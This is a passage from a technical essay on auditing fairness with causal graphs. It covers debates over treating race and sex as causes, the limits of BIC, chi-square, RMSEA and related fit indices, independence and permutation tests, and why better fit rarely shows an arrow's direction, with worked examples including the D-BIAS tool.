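Adjusting for C gives the total effect only if C closes every back-door path. In the example above, the auditor can put parental wealth in C. But if ancestry also affects income through something unrecorded, such as family contacts, X and Y still have a common cause that C doesn't capture. The auditor also has to be sure that X doesn't affect anything in C. Parental wealth can be included if race means only the child's own race, but a person's neighbourhood as an adult can't, because race may have affected where they could rent or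 buy.

Hidden common sources matter less if the only question is whether race affects the outcome directly. Maasch and colleagues' algorithm looks for the outcome's other direct causes, holds constant those that could link race to the outcome, and tests whether race and the outcome are still associated. If they are, it reports a direct arrow. Maasch and colleagues prove that a hidden variable doesn't make this result wrong unless it directly causes the outcome. Ancestry could therefore affect both race and schooling without causing an error, if it influenced income only through recorded variables. But the guarantee requires data on every direct cause of the outcome. A hiring file that leaves out interview performance, for example, wouldn't meet this condition.

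An auditor has better grounds for treating sex as a root than for treating race as one. A baby's sex is close to random, so girls and boys are born into similar families. Sex-selective abortion is an exception, because it makes a child's sex depend on the parents' preferences and access to clinics. Race is more likely to share common sources with other variables, since children usually inherit it from the same parents who pass on their wealth and address.

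### What does an arrow out of race mean?

The statistician Paul Holland gave the best-known version of the objection that nobody can manipulate a person's sex or race. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), he argued that a cause must be something the same person could have experienced differently. A patient who took a drug could have gone without it, but race and sex are attributes of a person, not treatments. His slogan was "no causation without manipulation". On this view, an arrow from sex to income has no clear meaning.

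Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) keeps Holland's standard but treats the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex as the cause, as experiments with matching CVs do. The effect begins when the decision-maker forms this perception, so everything earlier, including schooling, is background to adjust for rather than a mediator.

The result can depend on whether an audit measures the effect of belonging to a group from birth or the effect of the lender's perception of an applicant's group. Suppose "success" in the table of two groups and two occupations means getting a loan, and applicants already have their occupations when they apply. The effect of belonging to group 1 from birth is 24 points, all of it through occupation. The effect of the lender's perception is zero, because the lender approves the same share of both groups within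 each occupation.

Perceived race has a clearer meaning as a cause, but an auditor who uses it can no longer forbid occupation → race on grounds of time alone. A lender perceives an applicant's race long after the applicant has left school and found a job, so education and occupation could influence the perception. Finlay and colleagues cite research in which clothing and occupation affected how people perceived a person's race.

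In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Sen and Wasow instead treat race as a collection of elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change or vary within a group. A researcher could, for example, have one actor telephone landlords in two dialects. An auditor then has to apply the argument from time to each element separately, because a pay rise can change a person's neighbourhood but nothing after birth can change their ancestry. However, the effect of one element isn't the effect of race, and if the elements reinforce one another, adding up their separate effects won't give it either.

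The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She rejects the idea that race is a trait we could change while keeping everything else about a person the same. Like other constructivists, she sees race as a social category made up partly of the meanings and unequal treatment attached to it. An applicant who matched a Black applicant in everything but race would have had to live a very different life to end up with the same record.

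Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this objection to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow must connect two distinct things, one of which causes the other. Being unmarried doesn't cause a man to be a bachelor, for example, because it is part of what "bachelor" means. If expectations about women's work are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, then drawing an arrow from sex to those expectations wrongly treats part of sex as an effect of it. It would also be impossible to change sex while holding those expectations constant, so the direct effect of sex would be undefined.

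Clark Glymour, one of the inventors of the PC algorithm, and Madelyn Glymour defend the opposite view in a commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014). Ordinary and scientific usage supports them, since we say that the Moon causes tides although nobody can move it. It is also fairly easy to describe how someone's sex could have been different, because a sperm with the other sex chromosome could have fertilised the egg. Race is harder because a child with different ancestry would have had different parents. An auditor who attributes a lifetime effect to race has to specify how much of the family's history changes with it. In the example about parental wealth, that choice made the difference between 10 points and 22.

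Weinberger offers another defence of causal analysis in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022). He points out that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, rather than race itself. If employers call applicants back less often when the CV has a name they associate with Black people, that is evidence of discrimination, and no one has to imagine the same person with a different race.

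The constructivist objection seems strongest against dividing the lifetime effect of race or sex into direct and indirect parts, because neighbourhoods, schooling and expectations may be part of what race or sex is. It is weaker against an audit of a single decision, such as a loan refusal, because that decision is not part of what race is. "The bank refused her because of her race" can therefore still be a causal claim. Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the auditor must still decide which differences between applicants to hold constant, and that this requires a view about which kinds of treatment are unjust. That is right, but auditors already have to make such judgements when they label a mediator "explaining" or "redlining".

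Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that a method should match the kind of unfairness under investigation. In their example of a music school that admits violinists, people may ask how the school treats its applicants or about wider effects on careers and the community. The same approach can guide the choice of a sensitive attribute. To find out whether the audition judges favour men, an auditor should use the sex that the judges perceive, which a screen would hide. To find out why fewer girls reach the audition, the auditor needs sex from birth, because it may have affected who got violin lessons at the age of six.

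## What do fit indicators measure?

After deciding what the sensitive attribute stands for and orienting the edges, an auditor checks the graph against the data. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, defines fit as a model's ability to reproduce the data, and warns that a model can fit well without being valid. Auditors can check fit in three main ways. They can use BIC to compare one graph with another, structural equation software to compare the correlations a graph predicts with those in the data, and independence tests to examine the pairs of variables that the graph does not connect.

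### BIC

The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the probability of the data under the graph when its parameters take their best-fitting values, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of people. A lower score is better.

Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, derives the formula by asking how probable the data are under a model before anyone has estimated its parameters. For a graph G with parameters θ, that probability is an average over all the values the parameters might take:

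P(data | G) = ∫ P(data | θ, G) × p(θ | G) dθ

In a large sample, P(data | θ, G) has a narrow peak around the best-fitting values, so the integral depends mainly on the height of the peak, L, and its volume. The width of the peak along each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with k parameters the volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that don't grow with n gives

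ln P(data | G) ≈ ln L − (k/2) ln n

Multiplying by −2 gives BIC. The penalty for parameters therefore follows from probability theory. A graph with more parameters can produce a wider range of datasets, so each dataset is less probable under that graph.

If one graph's BIC is lower than another's by d, the data are about e^(d/2) times as probable under the first graph. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. Raftery calls a difference of up to 2 weak evidence, 2 to 6 positive, 6 to 10 strong, and over 10 very strong. A difference of 10 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 150.

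This example assumes that the earlier table of two groups and two occupations describes 1,000 people. The last column shows how much higher each graph's BIC is than that of the chain A → C → Y.

| Graph | k | Increase in −2 ln L | k ln n | Increase in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C → Y | 5 | 0 | 34.5 | 0 |
| The same with A → Y added | 7 | 0 | 48.4 | 13.8 |
| A → C ← Y | 6 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 67.6 |
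| C → Y, with A unconnected | 4 | 385.5 | 27.6 | 378.6 |

The chain needs one parameter for the size of the groups, two for the share of each group in c1 and two for the success rate in each occupation. Adding A → Y takes two more, because the success rate may now differ between groups within each occupation. It doesn't improve the fit, since the two groups succeed equally often in each occupation, so BIC rises by 2 × 6.9. The data are about 1,000 times as probable under the chain. (The other graphs in the chain's equivalence class have the same BIC as the chain.)

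Only differences in BIC are meaningful. The chain's BIC is about 3,595, but it would be about 7,159 if the sample were twice as large with the same proportions.

Some software reverses the sign of BIC. bnlearn, an R package for learning graphs, reports ln L − (k/2) ln n, so higher is better. BayesNetty's *bnlearn network* documentation notes that Gideon Schwarz used this form when he introduced the criterion in 1978. bnlearn's score is also half the size, so a difference of 5 in bnlearn is a difference of 10 on Raftery's scale. In D-BIAS, Ghai and Mueller's tool, lower is better, so the coloured bar turns green when BIC falls.

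BIC is an approximation, and Raftery acknowledges that its error doesn't generally vanish even with unlimited data, although it becomes small compared with the score. A BIC difference of one or two points is therefore a poor reason to choose a graph. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin objected more fundamentally. They agreed with Raftery that significance tests fail in large samples, but argued that BIC-based methods "only by serendipity manage to hit the target in special circumstances", as Gelman (2016) recalls.

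The model with the best score can also change from one sample to the next, and larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem (Preacher and Merkle, 2012). Raftery keeps every model within about 6 points of the best. In an analysis of crime with 15 possible explanatory variables, this reduced 32,768 models to 51. An auditor could do the same with graphs and calculate the effect of sex under each one that remains.

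### Chi-square, RMSEA, CFI and SRMR

BIC ranks the graphs that the auditor has thought of, and as Raftery points out, they may all be bad. To judge a single graph, social scientists often turn it into a structural equation model, in which each variable is typically a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. Once software has estimated the weights, the model predicts a covariance for every pair of variables. The chi-square statistic measures how far these predictions are from the data:

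χ² = 2 × (ln L of the saturated model − ln L of the graph)

The saturated model has enough parameters to reproduce every covariance exactly. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of variances and covariances minus the number of parameters in the graph. If the graph is right, chi-square will be close to df on average.

Suppose a graph has seven variables, including sex and age, which have no parents but may be correlated with each other. The data provide 7 variances and 21 covariances, 28 figures in all. If the graph has ten arrows, it uses 18 parameters: ten weights, seven variances and the covariance of sex and age. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of variables the graph does not join. A baseline model with no arrows has 20. Suppose that with 1,001 people, chi-square is 30 for the graph and 820 for the baseline.

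| Indicator | Calculation | Result | Usual standard for good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Probability of 30 or more on 10 df | 0.0009 | Above 0.05 |
| RMSEA | √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))] = √[20 / (10 × 1,000)] | 0.045 | 0.06 or less |
| CFI | 1 − (χ² − df) / (baseline χ² − baseline df) = 1 − 20/800 | 0.975 | 0.95 or more |

The chi-square test rejects the graph, while the other two indicators show a good fit, because they measure different things. The chi-square test checks whether chance alone could produce the mismatch if the graph were exactly right. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures the size of the mismatch per degree of freedom after subtracting the amount expected by chance. CFI, the comparative fit index, is the share of the baseline's misfit that the arrows remove, here 97.5%.

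A fourth indicator, the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), is roughly the typical difference between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. The usual limit is 0.08. SRMR can't be calculated from chi-square because it requires the correlations.

BIC can also compare the graph with the saturated model. The graph's BIC minus the saturated model's is χ² − df × ln n = 30 − 69 = −39, so BIC strongly favours the graph, even though the chi-square test rejects it.

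In an audit, the main weakness of RMSEA, CFI and SRMR is that they are averages. Leaving out an arrow between two variables adds about (n − 1) × ρ² to chi-square, where ρ is the correlation between them that the rest of the graph doesn't explain. The graph's chi-square is 20 above its degrees of freedom. Either ten missing arrows with correlations of 0.045 or one with a correlation of 0.14 would account for that. If the one missing arrow is sex → income, a correlation of 0.14 means that the shares of men and women with high incomes differ by about 14 percentage points, assuming the two groups are equally large and 40% of people overall have high incomes.

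A graph could therefore leave out a direct effect of 14 points and still have an RMSEA of 0.045 and a CFI of 0.975. If every other correlation matched, SRMR would be only about 0.03. Testing the missing arrow would reveal the problem, since adding it would cut chi-square from 30 to about 9 and BIC by about 14. If the misfit came from omitting ten weak arrows instead, adding any one of them would cut chi-square by only about 3, less than BIC's penalty of 6.9 for an extra parameter.

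Kenny similarly advises researchers whose models have few degrees of freedom to look for the source of the error instead of computing fit indices. RMSEA is particularly unreliable for such models. With 70 people and 1 degree of freedom, a chi-square of 2.098 is not statistically significant, yet it gives an RMSEA of 0.126, which most researchers would call poor.

### Where the cut-offs come from

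The usual cutoffs for CFI, RMSEA and SRMR come from a 1999 simulation study by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler. It had more than 95,000 citations by 2023, according to *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023). In such a study, researchers generate many datasets from a known model, fit the correct model and some wrong ones, and look for an index value that separates them.

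Hu and Bentler generated their data from a model with three factors, each with five indicators. A factor is an unmeasured trait, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from indicators such as questionnaire answers. The wrong models left out a correlation between factors or a link from a factor to an indicator. Groskurth and colleagues point out that neither error is possible in a model with one factor. A fairness graph of sex, education, occupation and income usually has no factors, so there is little reason to expect the same limits to separate right graphs from wrong ones.

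Groskurth and colleagues simulated a wide range of models and found that fit indices respond to sample size, the number of indicators, the estimation method and the number of answer options, as well as to errors in the model. They recommend working out a new cut-off for each application. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) describes a way to do this by simulating data suited to the model researchers want to test.

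Tailored cut-offs can change whether a model passes. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* calculates them for 34 published models with two methods. The average RMSEA cut-off was 0.024 with one method and 0.053 with the other, so the graph with an RMSEA of 0.045 would fail the first and pass the second. With the stricter method, none of the published models that could be compared had a good RMSEA, and 18% had a good CFI.

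Some critics reject the indices altogether. Kenny cites Paul Barrett, who would report only the chi-square test because the indices let researchers defend wrong models. Kenny thinks the indices are useful, but warns against computing many of them and reporting the one that gives the desired answer. An auditor can guard against this by choosing which indices to report before seeing the results.

Barrett's position seems too strict for large datasets, where a trivial error is enough to make a model fail the chi-square test. But he is right that a model with a good fit index can still contain a serious error, as in the example of the missing 14-point effect. An auditor who reports RMSEA or CFI should also list the largest differences between predicted and observed correlations, especially those involving the sensitive attribute.

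### Testing the independences a graph implies

An auditor can test each unjoined pair of variables directly, by checking whether the two are independent when we hold the parents of both constant. This gives one test for each missing edge, a list that the ecologist Bill Shipley calls a basis set. In the chain sex → education → occupation → income, three edges are missing:

| Missing edge | Held constant | Invented p-value |
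|---|---|---|
| sex – occupation | education | 0.40 |
| sex – income | occupation | 0.03 |
| education – income | sex and occupation | 0.50 |

Shipley combines the results in a single statistic called Fisher's C, which SEMgraph's *Missing edge testing implied by a DAG with Shipley's basis-set* and Shipley's own program, *shipley.test2*, both calculate:

C = −2 × Σ ln p

If the graph is right, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then −2 ln p follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum over m independent tests, C, follows one with 2m. Here C is 10.2 on 6 degrees of freedom, which gives an overall p-value of 0.12. The graph passes overall, even though the test of sex and income, the pair that matters most for the audit, fails at the 5% level with a p-value of 0.03. With three tests, one p-value that low could easily be chance, but an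 auditor should still report it.

The result also depends on which independence test the auditor uses. Shipley's program works from a covariance matrix, so it can detect only relationships that show up as correlations. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives an example in which one variable affects another but their correlation is exactly zero, because a common cause cancels the effect. When the noise isn't Gaussian, the variables are still dependent, and a more general test could detect this. A test based on correlation would wrongly support leaving out the arrow between them.

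No test of conditional independence for continuous variables, however general, keeps its error rate at the nominal 5% for every kind of data without further assumptions. So although some tests will fail even for a correct graph, nobody knows how many to expect, which makes the number of failed tests hard to interpret.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, deal with this problem by comparing a graph with random versions of itself. The test has three steps:

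1. List the independences that the graph implies between each variable and those it doesn't affect, given its parents. Count how many of them the data contradict.
2. Leave the arrows in place but shuffle the variables' names among the nodes, then count again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. If it is above 5%, the original is not significantly better than random.

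Shuffling preserves the number of independences and the number of variables held constant in each test. Errors in the tests should therefore affect the original and shuffled graphs to a similar degree.

Eulig and colleagues also calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If it is above 5%, the test can't reject the graph, because too many shuffled graphs imply the same conditional independencies. For the chain A → C → Y, there are six ways to assign the names, and two of them keep C in the middle. A third of the shuffled graphs are therefore equivalent to the original, and the test is uninformative even though the chain fits the table perfectly. For a chain of four variables, the share is 2 in 24, or 8%, which is still above the threshold. With five variables, it falls to 2 in 120, or just under 2%.

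Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets for which researchers had an accepted graph or a good estimate of one:

| Dataset | Variables | Records | Implied independences violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in a cloud computing service | 39 | 432 | 22% |

All three graphs did significantly better than their shuffled copies, despite having more violations than the 5% expected by chance. This supports using a baseline, although the accepted graphs may contain errors. Half of the independences implied by the car graph failed, so its fit provides only weak support for using it to calculate effects.

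The researchers also simulated experts with incomplete knowledge by adding, removing and reversing edges in known graphs. Across all their simulated settings, the test reliably rejected the altered graphs only when there were about one and a half times as many changes as true edges. On the real datasets, half as many changes as edges was enough. Eulig and colleagues concede that beating a random graph may seem an easy standard, but note that many graphs from simulated experts and learning algorithms failed to meet it.

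Requiring a graph to beat its shuffled copies is probably too weak a test for most audits. A graph of the Adult dataset could easily pass by placing the strong links between age, marital status and income correctly, even if it wrongly left out a weaker link between race and income. The test is better at detecting a graph that is wrong throughout than one with a single important error.

### Recent ways to judge a learned graph

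Auditors can't compare a learned graph with the true one, as researchers can with simulated data. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) notes that causal discovery has no standard validation method comparable to those in other areas of statistics and machine learning. The study examines resampling, in which the analyst runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the data and records how often each edge appears. An edge that appears in half the runs is clearly unreliable, but one that appears in every run may still be wrong, because an unmeasured common cause or biased selection affects all the subsets.

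Other methods look for contradictions. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) describes one in which the analyst learns graphs from different subsets of the variables and checks whether they agree. In another, the analyst uses such graphs to predict the relationship between two variables that were never given to the algorithm together. Contradictions and large prediction errors are signs of a problem, but the paper notes that these methods don't directly provide a statistical test with a known error rate.

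Their own test can find evidence against a graph in a single unusual event. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph contains X → Y, and something goes wrong elsewhere in the system. X then takes a value at least as extreme as those it normally takes one time in ten, while Y takes one as extreme as those it normally takes one time in 10,000. If X is Y's only cause, an event like this should happen only about one time in 1,000, so it is strong evidence against the graph.

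The method was designed for settings such as cloud computing and manufacturing, and it would be hard to use in most fairness audits. The analyst has to know where the disturbance began, or at least how many variables it directly affected. The theory also assumes that variables other than the source are continuous, but Adult records income only as above or below $50,000. A simpler version of the test requires a graph with at most one path between any two variables, so the graph could not include both a direct and an indirect effect of sex on income.

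*CausalGrade* (2026) proposes a score that analysts can apply to a causal graph without knowing the true structure, however they built the graph. A common score would make graphs easier to compare, but it still has to rely on an assumption about what makes a graph good.

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no shared standards for choosing between such assumptions, and that benchmarks often conceal them. In one experiment, they compared two algorithms on graphs of 50 variables with 1,000 samples. FLOP, which searches for the lowest BIC, was more accurate than a version of LiNGAM on randomly generated graphs, even though the data satisfied LiNGAM's assumptions. LiNGAM was more accurate on simple chains. Because which algorithm was more accurate depended on the kind of graph, an algorithm's high benchmark score is weak evidence that its graph of Adult is correct.

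### A graph that cannot fail

If an analyst joins every pair of variables, the graph has no missing edges to test. It has zero degrees of freedom, and its chi-square is zero whatever the data. RMSEA is undefined because its formula divides by the degrees of freedom. The permutation test is uninformative too, because all the shuffled copies are equivalent to the original. The usual starting graph for an audit, with sex, occupation and income all joined, has this problem.

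A graph with few missing edges is nearly untestable, because independence tests can check only the missing edges. For example, a graph of 15 variables that joins 100 of the 105 pairs implies only five testable claims. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) cites a review of hundreds of health studies in which most of the published graphs were dense but not complete.

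Analysts can also gradually approach a complete graph by adding an arrow each time a test fails. Each added arrow removes a test, so the results improve even if the new arrows are wrong. BIC discourages this by penalizing each parameter, and it can still be calculated for a complete graph. The other checks have no such safeguard once no degrees of freedom remain.

It is therefore worth reporting how many independences a graph implies and which variables they involve. If sex is joined to every other variable, the graph may pass entirely because of tests on other pairs, such as age and type of employer. Passing would then not be evidence that the arrows out of sex are right.

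### Sample size

The same error can pass or fail the chi-square test depending on how many people are in the data. Suppose the graph with ten degrees of freedom always has the amount of misfit that gives an RMSEA of 0.045:

| People | Typical chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 14 | 0.17 |
| 1,001 | 30 | 0.0009 |
| 10,001 | 210 | Close to zero |

Kenny considers the chi-square test reasonable for about 75 to 200 cases but says it is almost always significant with 400 or more. In a dataset the size of Adult, a test of one missing edge would usually detect a correlation of 0.015, which in Adult corresponds to a gap of little more than one percentage point in the share with high incomes. Few auditors would reject a graph solely because of a gap this small.

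Raftery gives an example from a study of occupational mobility among 9,227 people in the United States. One model had a chi-square of 770 on 781 degrees of freedom, which is a good fit. A simpler model with 209 fewer parameters had a chi-square of 1,167 on 990 degrees of freedom, so the chi-square test rejects it decisively. Yet the simpler model's BIC was about 1,500 points lower, and Raftery preferred it partly because each of its parameters had a clear meaning. That is a sensible choice for describing the main patterns of mobility, but it would be riskier in an audit if one of the discarded parameters represented a direct effect of sex.

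With small samples, serious errors can go unnoticed. If the graph's only error is a missing 14-point effect of sex on income, the overall chi-square test would miss it about four times in five with 201 people. A test of that one pair would still miss it about half the time. A p-value above 0.05 may therefore mean that the graph is right or that the sample is too small to show that it is wrong.

Confidence intervals help separate these cases. If the interval for the unexplained gap between women and men runs from −1 to 1 point, the auditor has good grounds to leave out the arrow. If it runs from −5 to 25 points, the model still passes the test, but the auditor can't tell whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

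### Testing a graph on the data that produced it

If the auditor checks a missing edge with the same test and data that the PC algorithm used to remove it, the check is certain to pass. In the earlier audit of 100 people, PC could easily miss the 24-point gap between the groups. Repeating the test would then give the same wrong result and make the graph look well supported.

Eulig and colleagues therefore warn that a learned graph can gain support only from independences that the algorithm didn't use and that don't follow from those it did. They tried the permutation test on graphs that three algorithms learned from the protein data, and only LiNGAM's did significantly better than shuffled copies. Even that result is weaker evidence than it would be for an expert's graph, because LiNGAM had already used the same data.

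Raftery demonstrates the general problem using data with no real effects. He generated an outcome and 50 explanatory variables for 100 cases, all random noise, and used a standard procedure to select the variables that best predicted the outcome. The procedure produced a model with four variables that appeared highly significant. The p-values were misleading because they were not adjusted for the search that selected the variables.

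An analyst who edits a graph by hand while watching its fit is also searching for a graph that fits the data. Someone who tries 20 changes and keeps the five that lower BIC has used the data to choose the graph, even if every change has a plausible justification.

The simplest solution is to split the data at random before starting, build the graph with one part and test it on the other. If PC misses the 24-point gap in its 100 people, a test on 1,000 others will almost certainly detect it. The auditor must not use the second part until the graph is final, because changing the graph after seeing the test results would make that data part of the search.

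Splitting the data can't reveal a fault that both parts share. Any large random part of the Adult dataset will have the same implausible surplus of husbands over wives, so an edge between sex and marital status would pass the test on held-out records. To find that kind of error, the auditor needs data from a different source, such as a later survey with its own sampling method.

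## Can a better fit show that an edge points the right way?

A better fit usually can't show that an edge points the right way. An auditor can check whether BIC falls after directing an edge, but BIC has the same value for every graph in an equivalence class, a property called score equivalence. The auditor therefore can't use BIC to choose between two directions that imply the same conditional independences.

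### Two arrows with the same score

Suppose that 480 of 600 men and 240 of 400 women in a dataset work full time. A graph with no edge between sex and hours gives both groups the overall full-time rate of 72%. Adding sex → hours lets the rate differ between men (80%) and women (60%). Adding hours → sex instead lets the share of men differ between full-time workers (67%) and part-time workers (43%).

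| Graph | −2 ln L, sex | −2 ln L, hours | k ln n | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 1,346.0 | 1,185.9 | 13.8 | 2,545.7 |
| sex → hours | 1,346.0 | 1,138.9 | 20.7 | 2,505.6 |
| hours → sex | 1,299.0 | 1,185.9 | 20.7 | 2,505.6 |

Including the edge in either direction lowers −2 ln L by 47.0 but adds a penalty of 6.9 for the extra parameter, so BIC falls by 40.1. The data are about 500 million times as probable with the edge as without it. This is evidence for the edge but not for its direction, because reversing the arrow doesn't change BIC.

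The tie doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let n(s, h) be the number of people with sex s and hours h, and let n(s) and n(h) be the totals for each. The best-fitting probability of that combination is

sex → hours: n(s)/n × n(s, h)/n(s) = n(s, h)/n

hours → sex: n(h)/n × n(s, h)/n(h) = n(s, h)/n

Both graphs give every person in the data the same probability, so L is the same. They also have the same number of parameters. If sex has r values and hours has q, the graph with the edge from sex to hours needs (r − 1) + r(q − 1) parameters and the graph with the edge reversed needs (q − 1) + q(r − 1), which both equal rq − 1.

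### Larger graphs

*A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013; first published in 1995) proves that any graph can be turned into any equivalent one by reversing "covered" arrows one at a time. An arrow is covered if its two ends have the same other parents. Reversing it affects only the terms for its two ends, and the cancellation above applies within each combination of the shared parents' values, so BIC doesn't change. All equivalent graphs therefore have the same BIC.

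In the chain sex → education → occupation → income, the first arrow is covered because neither sex nor education has another parent. Reversing it leaves education with no parents, so education → occupation becomes covered, and reversing that arrow makes occupation → income covered too. After all three reversals, the graph is income → occupation → education → sex. It makes income an indirect cause of sex, yet it has the same BIC as the original.

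*Learning Gaussian Networks* (2013) proves score equivalence for a Bayesian score on normally distributed variables, and *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) proves it for BIC in models that include unmeasured variables. But *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out that one Bayesian score, the BD metric, is not score equivalent for most priors, so it can break ties. If the prior treats all values of every probability as equally likely, the data on sex and hours are 1.19 times as probable under hours → sex as under sex → hours. This small preference for the absurd direction comes entirely from the prior, because a prior that is flat over one graph's probabilities isn't flat over the other's.

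Social scientists have the same problem with structural equation models. Equivalent models predict the same covariances, so chi-square, RMSEA, CFI and SRMR can't distinguish them either. *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis* (MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues, 1993) examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost universally ignored them. In three applications studied in detail, the equivalent models often offered meaningful alternative explanations of the data. A good RMSEA therefore supports every model in the class equally, including those that would lead an auditor to the opposite conclusion.

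### The green bar in D-BIAS

When Ghai and Mueller directed the seven undirected edges in their Adult graph, the bar in D-BIAS turned green each time, which they took to mean that the new graph fitted the data better. Each change may have improved the score, but a user could easily take a green bar as support for the chosen direction. Judging from the published method, the score could improve for two reasons even if the direction were wrong. Both are inferences, because Ghai and Mueller don't report results for the opposite arrows.

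An undirected edge in D-BIAS has no coefficient. The tool's scoring follows the approach in *Visual Causality Analysis Made Practical* (Wang and Mueller, 2017), which fits a regression for each variable on its parents and adds up the BICs of these regressions. Only an arrow makes one variable a parent of another, so an undirected edge adds no predictor to either variable's regression, and the score is the same as if there were no edge. Directing the edge adds a predictor to one regression. In the example of sex and hours, the bar would show an improvement of 40.1 points for either arrow.

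The bar could also turn green for an arrow that the data rule out. In the earlier table of two groups and two occupations, if the user has already drawn group → occupation, adding occupation → success lowers BIC by 165.7 points. Adding success → occupation instead lowers it by 98.1 points, so the bar is still green, but this arrow creates a false collider and leaves BIC 67.6 points higher than occupation → success would.

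The edge between gender and race that Ghai and Mueller deleted from their COMPAS graph is a real example. The association is strong enough that, in a graph of these two variables alone, an arrow in either direction would have lowered BIC by more than 10 points. Relying on the bar would have strongly encouraged a user to draw a false arrow.

For many edges, the green bar was almost guaranteed. PC keeps an edge between two numerical or two-valued variables only if the association passes its tests, which at the 1% level requires a chi-square of about 6.6. With 3,000 records, BIC's penalty for one parameter is 8.0 points. An edge that passes PC's tests will therefore usually improve BIC too, and the improvement mostly repeats what PC found in the same data.

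Variables with several categories may make a green bar even easier to get. Wang and Mueller count one parameter for each incoming arrow. But an arrow between sex and marital status, which has seven categories in Adult, adds six coefficients, and the standard formula would apply a penalty of 48 points for them in a sample of 3,000. If D-BIAS applies a penalty of only 8 points, an arrow between two unrelated variables with the same numbers of categories would turn the bar green about one time in four.

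The bar is more useful when a user proposes an edge that the algorithm left out. When Wang and Mueller added an arrow from engine displacement to fuel economy in a dataset on cars, BIC rose by about 2 points, which counted slightly against the addition. They also warned in an earlier paper, *The Visual Causality Analyst* (2016), that a partly directed graph always needs further verification.

A simple change would make the bar informative about direction. The tool could score a fully directed graph from the equivalence class before the user directs an edge, instead of treating undirected edges as absent. With a score-equivalent measure of fit, the bar would then stay at zero for any choice that remained in the class and move only when a choice contradicted the learned independences.

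### Mixing linear and logit equations

The other explanation is that D-BIAS mixes two kinds of equation. It uses linear regression for numerical variables and a multinomial logit model, which predicts the probability of each category, for categorical ones. This mixture isn't score equivalent, so one direction can score better because of the shape of the distributions.

Suppose 1,000 people work 20, 40 or 60 hours a week, and men make up 10%, 50% and 90% of these groups. The table shows how much each arrow lowers −2 ln L when hours are numerical and sex is categorical. Each arrow adds one parameter.

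| People working 20, 40 and 60 hours | sex → hours | hours → sex |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 800 and 100 | 137.0 | 147.2 |
| 300, 400 and 300 | 484.5 | 441.7 |

When most people work 40 hours, hours → sex scores about 10 points better than sex → hours, which counts as strong evidence on Raftery's scale. When hours are more spread out but the share of men at each number of hours stays the same, sex → hours scores about 43 points better. If the analyst treats hours as three categories instead, the two directions score the same in both datasets.

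*Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf, 2009) explains the asymmetry. A linear equation with Gaussian noise for sex → hours implies that men's and women's hours follow two bell curves of equal width. If hours → sex is right and hours have no other cause, everyone's hours together should follow a single bell curve. A mixture of two different bell curves is never a bell curve, so the two models can describe the same data only if sex and hours are unrelated.

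Janzing and colleagues treat this as useful information about causation, and it can be if hours follow one of these patterns. Hours in Adult don't come close to following any of them, because so many people report working exactly 40. The better score then goes to whichever wrong description fits the data more closely, and there is little reason to expect that description to have the correct causal direction.

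If every equation is linear, equivalent graphs fit equally well again, although linear equations describe two-valued variables poorly. An arrow in either direction between sex and full-time work then lowers −2 ln L by 48.8 instead of 47.0. *CausalGuard* (2026), which presents a method for estimating effects when the graph is uncertain, uses linear equations throughout for simplicity, but notes that a logistic equation would be more principled for a two-valued treatment.

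### When fit does bear on direction

Fit can provide evidence about an arrow's direction if reversing the arrow creates or removes a v-structure. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people has 250 men raised in cities, 250 men raised in rural areas, 250 women raised in cities and 250 women raised in rural areas. The share in professional jobs is 90% for city-raised men, 50% for rural-raised men, 50% for city-raised women and 10% for rural-raised women.

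BIC is 32.0 points lower for sex → job ← region than for sex ← job ← region. The second graph implies that men are more likely than women to come from cities, because men and people from cities are both overrepresented in professional jobs. It predicts 290 men from cities, but there are 250. The first graph's better fit is evidence about the direction of the edge between sex and job, if the usual assumptions hold.

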